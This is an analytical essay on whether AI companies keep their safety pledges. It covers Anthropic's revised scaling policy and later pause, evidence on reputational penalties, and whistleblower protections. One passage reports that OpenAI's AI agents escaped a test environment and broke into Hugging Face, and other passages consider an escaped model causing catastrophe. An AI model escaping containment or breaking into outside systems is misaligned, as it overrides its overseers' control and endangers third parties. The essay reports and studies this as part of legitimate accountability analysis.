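On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and setting public safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and include a strong argument that not even well-funded attackers could steal a highly dangerous model. Anthropic writes of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its models in a few situations that depend on what its competitors are doing.

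Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. This weakened its case when it tried to persuade governments and other companies to act. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might not be able to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

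All three rest on the argument that if Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world might then be more dangerous than if Anthropic had kept going.

The weakness in this defence is that Anthropic knew about the third problem from the start. In the same post, it says it recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company, and hoped that governments would be cooperating by then. But a pledge to pause until safeguards are ready is needed only when they are hard to put in place. If Anthropic would pause only when others did, it could have said so in 2023, and its statement to the British government would have been quite different.

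Critics also object to how Anthropic's staff described the policy. One says employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company, often in reply to complaints that Anthropic was speeding up the AI race. Others say people made career decisions relying on the pause pledge. Defenders at Anthropic answer that the first version of a new kind of policy was always going to change radically, and that they had expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. One of them says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

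The documents partly support both sides. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a September 2023 post by Anthropic staff, says that the company "has formally committed" to the policy. But the policy's first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and anyone who read that the framework would "evolve" knew that Anthropic could amend it. Still, most readers would expect a framework that evolves to get better tests and updated safeguards, not to lose its central promise.

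Anthropic made the change openly, announcing and explaining it and keeping the old versions online. If anyone was misled, it was in 2023, by people who described the policy as fixed when it could be amended, and they may have believed it themselves. A pledge that can be amended binds only as strongly as the process for changing it, though it can still have value, as laws do even though legislatures can repeal them. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; none of these people works for a rival or for the public. Anthropic publishes the change no later than the day it takes effect.

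### A pause without a pledge

Anthropic has amended the policy four more times since February 2026, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. That version revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which a company crosses if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal pace, probably because AI is doing much of the work. Anthropic now guarantees access to its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff, rather than to everyone with regular clearance, but it must also disclose each redaction in the public version.

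Four months later, in an amended prospectus of 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The 2025 versions of the policy had a similar threshold, a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development, that called for safeguards stronger than ASL-3, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without the required safeguards. Under that text, the company might have had to stop training until the safeguards were ready. The new text requires it to carry out security research, keep central logs of its AI development, assess its models' behaviour and submit its reports to outside review.

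Anthropic then paused anyway, announcing on 30 November that it would delay the release of its next AI model until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company is also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

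Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its pledge to pause, though no rule required it to. The old pledge may have mattered less than its critics thought, if the same executives would have made similar decisions without it. But the old policy would have kept the company from training until the safeguards existed, however long that took. The company now decides for itself in January whether it has made enough progress, and nobody could accuse it of breaking its word if it resumed too early.

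### Costly promises that companies kept

The ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest case of a developer keeping a pledge that was burdensome to it. Anthropic has also kept a few other pledges. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It has kept to its schedule of risk reports, with one in February and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early, by its own assessment. These other pledges took work to keep, but none required the company to give up a product or a lead.

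In September 2026, Anthropic made a more demanding promise, to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators had started work by November, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Letting outsiders in puts a company's secrets at risk, but it also makes the company's other promises easier to check.

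Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, partly agrees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. That seems right. But Amodei is describing sacrifices for the company's mission, and only sacrifices made to keep a promise are evidence that pledges bind.

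Most of these examples come from Anthropic, perhaps because it keeps its promises better than other companies, or because it makes more of them and publishes more about what happened.

### What stays out of sight

The table sorts the main cases and shows how each became known.

| Pledge | What happened | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights (sixteen companies) | Unknown for eleven; partial evidence for five | The companies' own documents, or silence |
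| Publish a safety framework (sixteen companies) | Ten kept it, some late; six openly didn't | Anyone could look |
| Publish a report on each significant new model (Google) | Reinterpretation, then a late report | The report was missing at release |
| A fifth of computing power (OpenAI) | Probably a hidden breach, then reinterpretation | Insiders talked to a journalist |
| Tests every three months (Anthropic) | Brief hidden breach, then open revision | Anthropic's own review |
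| Stronger safeguards for more dangerous models (Anthropic) | Kept at ASL-3, after narrowing the standard | Anthropic's announcement |
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready (Anthropic) | Open revision | Anthropic's announcement |

Nearly everything in the last column is either something a company chose to publish or something anyone could see was missing. The exception is the information about OpenAI's computing promise, which came to light only after the team had fallen apart. If the team's leaders had stayed and kept quiet, the promise might now count as unfinished, or even as kept.

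Nobody can count how often companies break their pledges in secret, because outsiders learn only of the breaches that are exposed. Suppose they have learned of one serious hidden breach. If such breaches have a 50% chance of being exposed, the best guess is that there have been about two. If the chance is 5%, the best guess is about twenty. Estimating that chance would require knowing about the breaches that nobody has exposed. Open revisions always appear in the record and, unsurprisingly, make up much of it.

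The public record also omits many pledges that companies keep. If a company keeps its models isolated for three years, journalists have nothing to report. Security teams that do what their company promised have no reason to announce it, and may have been told not to. The record therefore leaves out the worst behaviour and much of the good behaviour, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

Outsiders have occasionally been able to see information that developers did not publish. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2, the level at which its threshold applies. METR then read the unredacted version of the report. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97 and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed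 the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this view. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it did not show how close the company was to the threshold.

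## Does a developer's reputation suffer when it breaks a safety pledge?

Hidden breaches sometimes come to light, as OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power did. The company can then lose customers, investors or recruits, even if no court penalizes it. Economists have worked out when the threat of such losses should make a company keep its promises, and have measured how often the losses follow a breach. Whether they do depends largely on whom the breach harms.

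### What a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would deliver the quality it promised if no court could enforce the promise. In their model, buyers can't judge a product until they have bought it, but they share everything they learn with each other. A firm that sells shoddy goods at the full price makes a quick profit, but by the next period every buyer knows, and nobody trusts its promises of quality again.

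Even if every buyer hears about cheating, a firm will still cheat if competition has pushed its price down to cost, because it then earns nothing from future sales that it couldn't earn elsewhere. Honesty is profitable only if the price stays far enough above cost that the future profits, discounted to today, exceed the one-off gain from cheating. Buyers who want reliable quality therefore have to pay a premium. Klein and Leffler also think that spending on things like advertising, which is worthless if the firm loses its customers, is a sign that the firm means to keep its word.

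In the earlier example, being caught breaking its promise cost Company A $1 billion, the value of an extra $100 million a year from trusting customers at an interest rate of 10%. A competitor that sells at cost has no such profits to lose if it breaks the same promise. So a company with a good reputation has more to lose, provided the reputation earns it money.

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers learn about quality by using the product. Company A's customers could use its models every day without learning whether it isolates its unreleased ones. Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know which firm made each product. When buyers don't know, one firm's poor quality hurts the whole industry. If a model escaped from Company A and the public concluded that AI companies in general were careless, Company B would be harmed too.

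### Why reputations wear away

In Klein and Leffler's model, everyone learns of every breach. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) examines what happens when outsiders see only imperfect signs of a breach.

Suppose Company A is either principled and always keeps its pledge, or opportunistic and keeps it only when that serves its interests. Outsiders think the two are equally likely. They can't see inside the company, but they hear about accidents. As before, a careful company has a 10% chance of an accident each year and a careless one has a 15% chance.

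If outsiders expect an opportunistic company to be careless this year, an accident lowers their confidence that Company A is principled from 50% to 40%. But suppose outsiders know that fear of losing reputation has made even opportunistic companies careful. An accident is then equally likely at either kind of company, so their confidence stays at 50%. Since nobody would punish an accident, an opportunistic Company A has no reason to be careful and must be careless at least some of the time. Over the years it has slightly more accidents than a principled company would, and outsiders eventually work out which kind it is.

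An excellent reputation doesn't stop a company from breaking its safety pledges. If outsiders are 99% sure that Company A is principled, one accident lowers their confidence only to 98.5%. Because a single lapse barely hurts its reputation, the company is tempted to lapse repeatedly.

Cripps and his colleagues' finding that reputations wear away applies to the very long run. They accept that a patient company can benefit from its reputation early on, and that a reputation can last if something, such as changes of management, keeps renewing outsiders' uncertainty. The race between AI developers may end before reputations wear away enough to matter.

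The model also applies only if outsiders receive some information. If they would see exactly the same thing whether or not Company A isolated its AI models, its reputation would not change, and it would have no commercial reason to isolate them. For a pledge about internal containment, this may be closer to the truth than assuming that outsiders see an accident report every few years.

### Whom markets punish

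There is good evidence about what happens to firms caught in misconduct, but nobody can measure what happens to those that get away with it. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines all 585 firms that US authorities took action against from 1978 to 2002 for misrepresenting their finances. On average, the firms lost 38% of their market value when the news came out.

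Karpoff, Lee and Martin divided this loss into three parts. About a quarter corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated, and 8.8% reflected the fines and lawsuits that investors expected. They attributed the remaining two thirds to reputation, meaning that investors expected customers, suppliers and lenders to offer the firm worse terms from then on. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million per firm. It was larger for firms that relied more on informal understandings with the people they dealt with, as Klein and Leffler's theory would predict.

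"Reputation" here is whatever the other two parts don't explain, so it may include other things investors learned from the scandal, such as that the managers were incompetent. The study also covers only firms that the authorities caught. The chance of being caught was between 40% and 80%, based on a very rough comparison with the number of firms that corrected their accounts. Company A's chance of being caught is presumably much lower, since auditors check a listed firm's accounts every year and nobody has to check Company A's containment.

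Enforcement cases in the United States tend to become public in stages over several years, which makes the reputational loss hard to measure. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses cleaner data from Britain, where regulators at that time announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the fine. In 40 cases from 2001 to 2011, firms' share prices over three days were on average 1.68% lower than the whole market's movement would have predicted. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines.

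That average combines two groups. In 26 cases the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable financial products, and its shares fell by an average of 2.62%. In the other 14 the firm had harmed third parties, people who don't trade with it, as when a bank neglected the rules against money laundering. Their shares rose by an average of 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, although the fines were, if anything, larger. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a fall of 1 or 2%. But the difference between the groups is statistically significant, and the same pattern appeared when Armour and his colleagues added 40 cases with messier data.

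Pollution is a closer parallel to a failure of AI safety, because most of the victims have no dealings with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and shares fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. About a fifth of the loss remained after allowing for legal costs, and this remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and on more recent cases, and found no significant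 reputational penalty in either.

An earlier paper, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), explains the logic with the example of an electroplating firm that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they can't take their business elsewhere because they were never customers. The firm's customers could leave, but the quality of the plating hasn't changed.

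### What this means for a catastrophe

If an escaped AI model caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would be people who had never bought anything from its developer. The developer's customers and shareholders might be harmed too, but they bear only a tiny share of the risk, and they benefit from faster development in the meantime.

In the British figures, the reputational loss was 2.31% of a firm's value when customers or investors were the victims. Suppose that Company A is worth $100 billion and that, as before, breaking its pledge would gain it $100 million, cost it $20 million for certain and carry a 5% chance of exposure. A 2.31% loss would be about $2.3 billion, so the expected penalty would be about $115 million, which is more than the gain, and Company A would keep its pledge. If exposure did not hurt its reputation, as seems to happen when third parties are the victims, breaking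 the pledge would cost only the $20 million, and Company A would break it. The 2.31% figure may be too high for a company this large, since larger firms in the sample lost a smaller share of their value.

Armour and his colleagues similarly argued in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because the market imposes none.

A developer that hides a breach is also lying, and people might punish the lie regardless of whom it harmed. The pollution studies offer little support for this. Their cases include the chemical company FMC, which prosecutors indicted in 1980 for giving the Environmental Protection Agency false data about its discharges into a West Virginia river. But nobody seems to have analyzed the polluters that lied separately from those that only had spills.

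### Who could punish an AI developer

Business customers have the most direct power over a developer, and they have used it. In September 2026, after customers objected, Anthropic dropped a rule under which it kept business users' data for 30 days, according to The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026). Anthropic named the replacement Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which suggests that the rule had been at least partly a safety measure. If so, customers pressed a developer to weaken a safety measure because it affected their own data.

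Consumers react to failures they can see. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of publicly reported failures of AI applications, found that almost 90% had damaged the reputation of the organisation using the AI. In about a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, and the organisation often took the system offline, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay. A high share is to be expected, because publicly reported failures are bound to make somebody look bad. It is much harder to find consumers who left a developer because of something it did with a model they had never used.

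Recruits may care more than customers. Some people say they made career decisions relying on Anthropic's pledge to pause, and a researcher resigned from the company in September 2026, criticising its safety practices, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Skilled researchers are scarce and understand what a broken pledge means, so they are better placed than most customers to penalise a developer for breaking one. But one resignation doesn't show a trend, and outsiders can't see the much better evidence, such as a fall in applications or a rise in refused offers.

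In Karpoff, Lee and Martin's study, investors punished firms that had deceived them, but a broken safety pledge need not cost investors anything. They may even see strict promises as a drawback. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic 8.0 for governance but said the score could fall to 5.5 once Anthropic published the details of who controlled it.

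Companies' disclosures to investors follow the same pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered system failures far more often than harms to society, and they seemed to catch up with the incidents only where somebody could hold the company to account. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus has little about the risks to anyone other than investors.

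Governments are powerful customers as well as regulators, but in the best-known example, a government punished a developer for sticking to a restriction rather than for breaking a pledge. In early 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's technology in autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled this unlawful in August, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026). Anthropic now warns investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

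Campaigners for AI safety have less power than any of these groups, but they read documents closely. In October 2026 somebody leaked an AI regulation bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that other advocates were angrier and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Public criticism evidently influences Anthropic to some extent. But in this case the critics could read the text, and Anthropic could easily change a draft.

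### After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to give up its unilateral pledge to pause is the closest thing to a test of whether abandoning a safety pledge hurts a developer's reputation, because the company had built its name on safety.

Anthropic's business did not visibly suffer. Revenue rose from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. Third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than the previous quarter's, growth that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls disappointing by the company's standards. He blames models that compared poorly with OpenAI's and customers' worries about data retention, and mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. None of these explanations involves the pledge. The Associated Press reports that the company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock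 market in November. There is little public evidence about staff beyond the September resignation, which came seven months after the pledge changed.

It is a weak test, though, because Anthropic revised its pledge openly. Customers may react differently to a new policy they dislike than to finding out that a company lied to them. Dropping the pledge also did customers no harm, and may have given them better models sooner.

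Other events also make it hard to tell whether the change hurt Anthropic. Demand for AI that writes code was growing quickly, and the dispute with the Pentagon came at about the same time as the change, so people who admired the company's stand on weapons may have forgiven it for the policy. Anthropic also ran into trouble with the White House in the first half of the year, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*. When revenue more than triples in six months, a loss of 5 or 10% of customers could easily go unnoticed. Customers who objected to the change may also have had nowhere better to go, since Anthropic's main competitors had not promised to pause on their own either.

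### Is safety part of the product?

Amodei has long argued that safety and sales go together, and told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what companies want to buy, because "businesses value trust and reliability". This is plausible, since a business that puts a chatbot in front of its customers takes the blame when the chatbot misbehaves, and so has good reason to pay more for a reliable one. Axios credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in mid-2026 largely to its early focus on business customers. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's own reputation among the risks to the company, which suggests that the company's name has commercial value.

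But business customers pay mostly for safety that protects them. A bank wants a model that doesn't invent figures or leak account details. It gets the same model whether or not the developer isolates its unreleased models, just as the electroplater's customers got the same plating.

Customers might still treat carelessness in one area as a sign of carelessness in others. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine suggest that people who learn a firm has falsified documents or dumped waste may begin to doubt its products too, but they found no such effect large enough to appear in share prices. The effect could be stronger for AI developers, because the same engineers and security systems may protect both unreleased models and customers' data. If a bank heard that Company A had left its most dangerous model on an ordinary server, it would have good reason to ask where Company A kept the bank's files.

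The pause Anthropic announced in November may provide some evidence about whether caution helps a developer keep customers. If business customers pay for caution, most of them should stay even if a competitor releases something better during the pause, though they might also stay because switching is a nuisance.

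## Can employees hold a company to its pledge?

Few of Company A's customers will ask whether it isolates its unreleased models, but the engineers who run those models already know. If managers decide to move a model to an ordinary cluster, an employee has to move it, and that employee can challenge the decision.

An employee can object inside the company by telling her manager or the board that a move breaks the pledge. She can also refuse to do the work, resign, or tell somebody outside, such as a regulator or a journalist. Objecting and refusing raise *c*, the certain cost of a breach, and telling an outsider raises *p*, the chance of exposure.

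### What a written pledge gives an objector

If Company A had made no pledge, an engineer who disliked the move could only offer her opinion about the risk, and her manager might well know more about it than she does. Because the pledge exists, she can ask whether the move complies with it and doesn't have to win an argument about the risk. The manager then has to explain why the move complies, ask for an exception or drop the plan. A request for an exception leaves a record that a director or a court can find later.

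A pledge also makes it easier for colleagues to object together. Engineers may disagree about how dangerous a model is, but if the company pledged to keep it isolated and it can reach the internet, they can agree that the company has broken its pledge. A broken promise is also much easier for a journalist to explain to readers than a dispute about risk.

Whether employees can hold a company to its pledge depends on the wording. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power gave Jan Leike's team a figure to cite, but it was loose enough that the company could refuse one request after another without clearly breaking it.

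### How likely is it that somebody talks?

Suppose *n* people know about a hidden breach, and each has the same chance *q* of revealing it within a year, whatever the others do. The chance that one person keeps quiet is 1 − *q*, and the chance that all of them do is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The exposure probability is whatever remains:

***p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ**

| People who know | Exposure in a year if *q* is 2% | Exposure in a year if *q* is 0.2% |
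|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 33% | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% |

A secret becomes harder to keep as more people know it and as time passes, even if each person is very unlikely to talk. If 20 people know about a breach and each has a 2% chance of exposing it in any year (*q*), the chance of exposure is 33% after one year and 70% after three.

With the figures from the earlier example, Company A keeps its pledge if the chance of exposure is above 8%. If *q* is 2%, at least five people must know about a breach for the chance to be that high. If *q* is 0.2%, at least 42 must know.

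These values of *q* are invented, and nobody has measured the real one at an AI developer. The formula also makes some generous assumptions.

Managers can choose how many people know, and the need to prevent theft gives them a good reason to keep the number small. According to the table, the 200 or more staff to whom Anthropic guarantees its unredacted risk reports should be more than enough. But these staff learn only what the reports' writers include, so someone who reads that containment is adequate may not know if it isn't.

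Managers can also choose who knows. If Company A picks the 20 people it trusts most, and each has a 0.2% chance of talking instead of 2%, the chance of exposure falls from 33% to 4%.

Colleagues also do not decide independently whether to speak up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Company A's staff trust its reporting channels, in which case each has a 4% chance of speaking up, and a 50% chance that they have just watched a colleague lose her job for doing so, in which case nobody will. The average is still 2%, but with 200 people the chance of exposure is about 50%, compared with 98% under the formula, which assumes independence.

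Having more witnesses can make exposure less likely, because each may hope that somebody else will take the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, after a 1985 paper by Andreas Diekmann. Suppose the benefit each witness gets from exposure is twice the harm they would suffer by speaking up. Speaking and waiting are then equally attractive to a witness when there is a 50% chance that nobody else will speak. With two witnesses, each therefore speaks half the time, and the breach comes out 75% of the time. With 200, each speaks so rarely that it comes out only about 50% of the time. Real people are less calculating, and some speak up whatever their colleagues do, but the model is a reason not to read the bottom row of the table too literally.

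### Money and silence

Speaking up can cost employees a lot of money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. To keep nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned, he had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down only after the press reported the terms.

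Evidence on reputation suggests that investors hardly react when a breach endangers third parties, so fear of a lower share price should do little to stop staff who own shares from exposing one. The threat of losing the shares altogether is a much stronger deterrent, because the company can aim it at one person.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that without effective government oversight, staff were "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public", according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. Sayidali and colleagues add that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't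 help either, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and most of what worried the signatories was legal.

Money can also encourage people to talk. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), the regulator responsible for policing such fraud. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the whistleblower lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties.

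Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales attribute much of the gap to a federal law that gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, since much health care fraud is against the government. No such reward exists for exposing a broken safety pledge. The study covers only frauds that came out, so it doesn't show how many employees knew something and kept quiet. It suggests that *q* depends heavily on what happens to people who talk, which a company or a legislature can change.

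### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first American law written for whistleblowers at AI developers. It requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers or breaches of the law. The employer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Anthropic already had an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its own safety policy. The legal requirement makes it harder for a chief executive to stop complaints from reaching the board.

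The law protects only some employees from retaliation. Early drafts of the bill also covered contractors, who often outnumber employees in the industry, and board members. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the final amendment left only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* says it is unclear which employees fit that description. The engineer who changes Company A's network settings might not, although she would be the first to know about the breach. An employee who reports a danger rather than a violation must also have reason to believe that it could be catastrophic, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees, as CalMatters notes, but the law offers no reward for reporting.

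An older California law may matter more. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a violation of any law, whether to a government agency or inside the company. SB 53 makes published frameworks binding on large developers, so an engineer who reports that her employer is ignoring its framework is reporting a violation of state law, whatever her job title. The older law would probably protect her if Company A's isolation pledge was in its framework, but she would have a much weaker case if the company made the pledge only in a blog post or an interview.

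Federal law has no general equivalent. Whistleblower protections in the private sector mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud on the shareholders of a listed company. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with contractors also covered. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, but neither version was law when they wrote in August.

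The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and if a worker is treated worse after making a report, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. But it too is meant for reports of illegal acts, and it is uncertain how much it would help an engineer in San Francisco.

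These laws offer little protection to an employee who goes to a journalist first. The California laws protect reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them, and the EU directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances. Outside evaluators such as METR are not government agencies, so an employee who tells them too much may also have no protection.

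### The dismissals at OpenAI

That gap mattered in October 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident. At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

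On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI told her she had gone into an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked.

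OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that there had been more than one violation and that they went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not published the details.

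Outsiders can't settle this. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company annoyed with an employee may look harder for violations and find real ones. Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case with the same problem, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and almost nobody can prove a link between her objections and the dismissal.

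For the remaining staff, though, the truth may matter less than what they believe. If they conclude that OpenAI punishes people for talking to evaluators, *q* falls for everybody at once, and that is when the exposure formula is least accurate. The three wrote that colleagues were already afraid to speak, though as the injured party they had every reason to think so.

The dismissals also drew attention to what the three were worried about. Their letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside safety evaluators into the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing. An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations, and OpenAI sent the memo to NPR. If OpenAI now reduces METR's access, reporters will know where to look and whom to call, whereas before October few people outside the industry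 would have noticed.

### When the staff act together

A company can replace a few employees much more easily than hundreds. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and who led the safety team with Jan Leike. Altman was back as chief executive in less than a week.

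No safety pledge was publicly at issue, and many employees may have thought the board had behaved badly. But the episode shows how much staff can raise *c* when most of them want the same thing, and that they may want what the chief executive wants. Many also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If a board dismissed its chief executive for breaking a safety pledge, the staff might defend either the pledge or him.

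People who disagreed with OpenAI's direction mostly left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had gone by that August. According to The Next Web, the safety teams that OpenAI then closed included AGI Readiness, which it disbanded in October 2024 when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Resignations deprive the company of expertise and may attract attention, so they add to *c*. But each one also removes a person who would have noticed the next breach and objected to it. Some people who leave can still be useful from outside. For example, Brundage, Dreksler and others later wrote the proposal for auditing frontier developers.

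The largest collective actions since then have not asked companies to keep a pledge. In early 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Anthropic, a rival, had lost government business over those limits. In July more than 1,200 staff of leading developers, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signing a letter alongside one's executives takes little courage. But these letters show staff how many colleagues share their worries, which an engineer thinking of objecting alone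 would not otherwise know.

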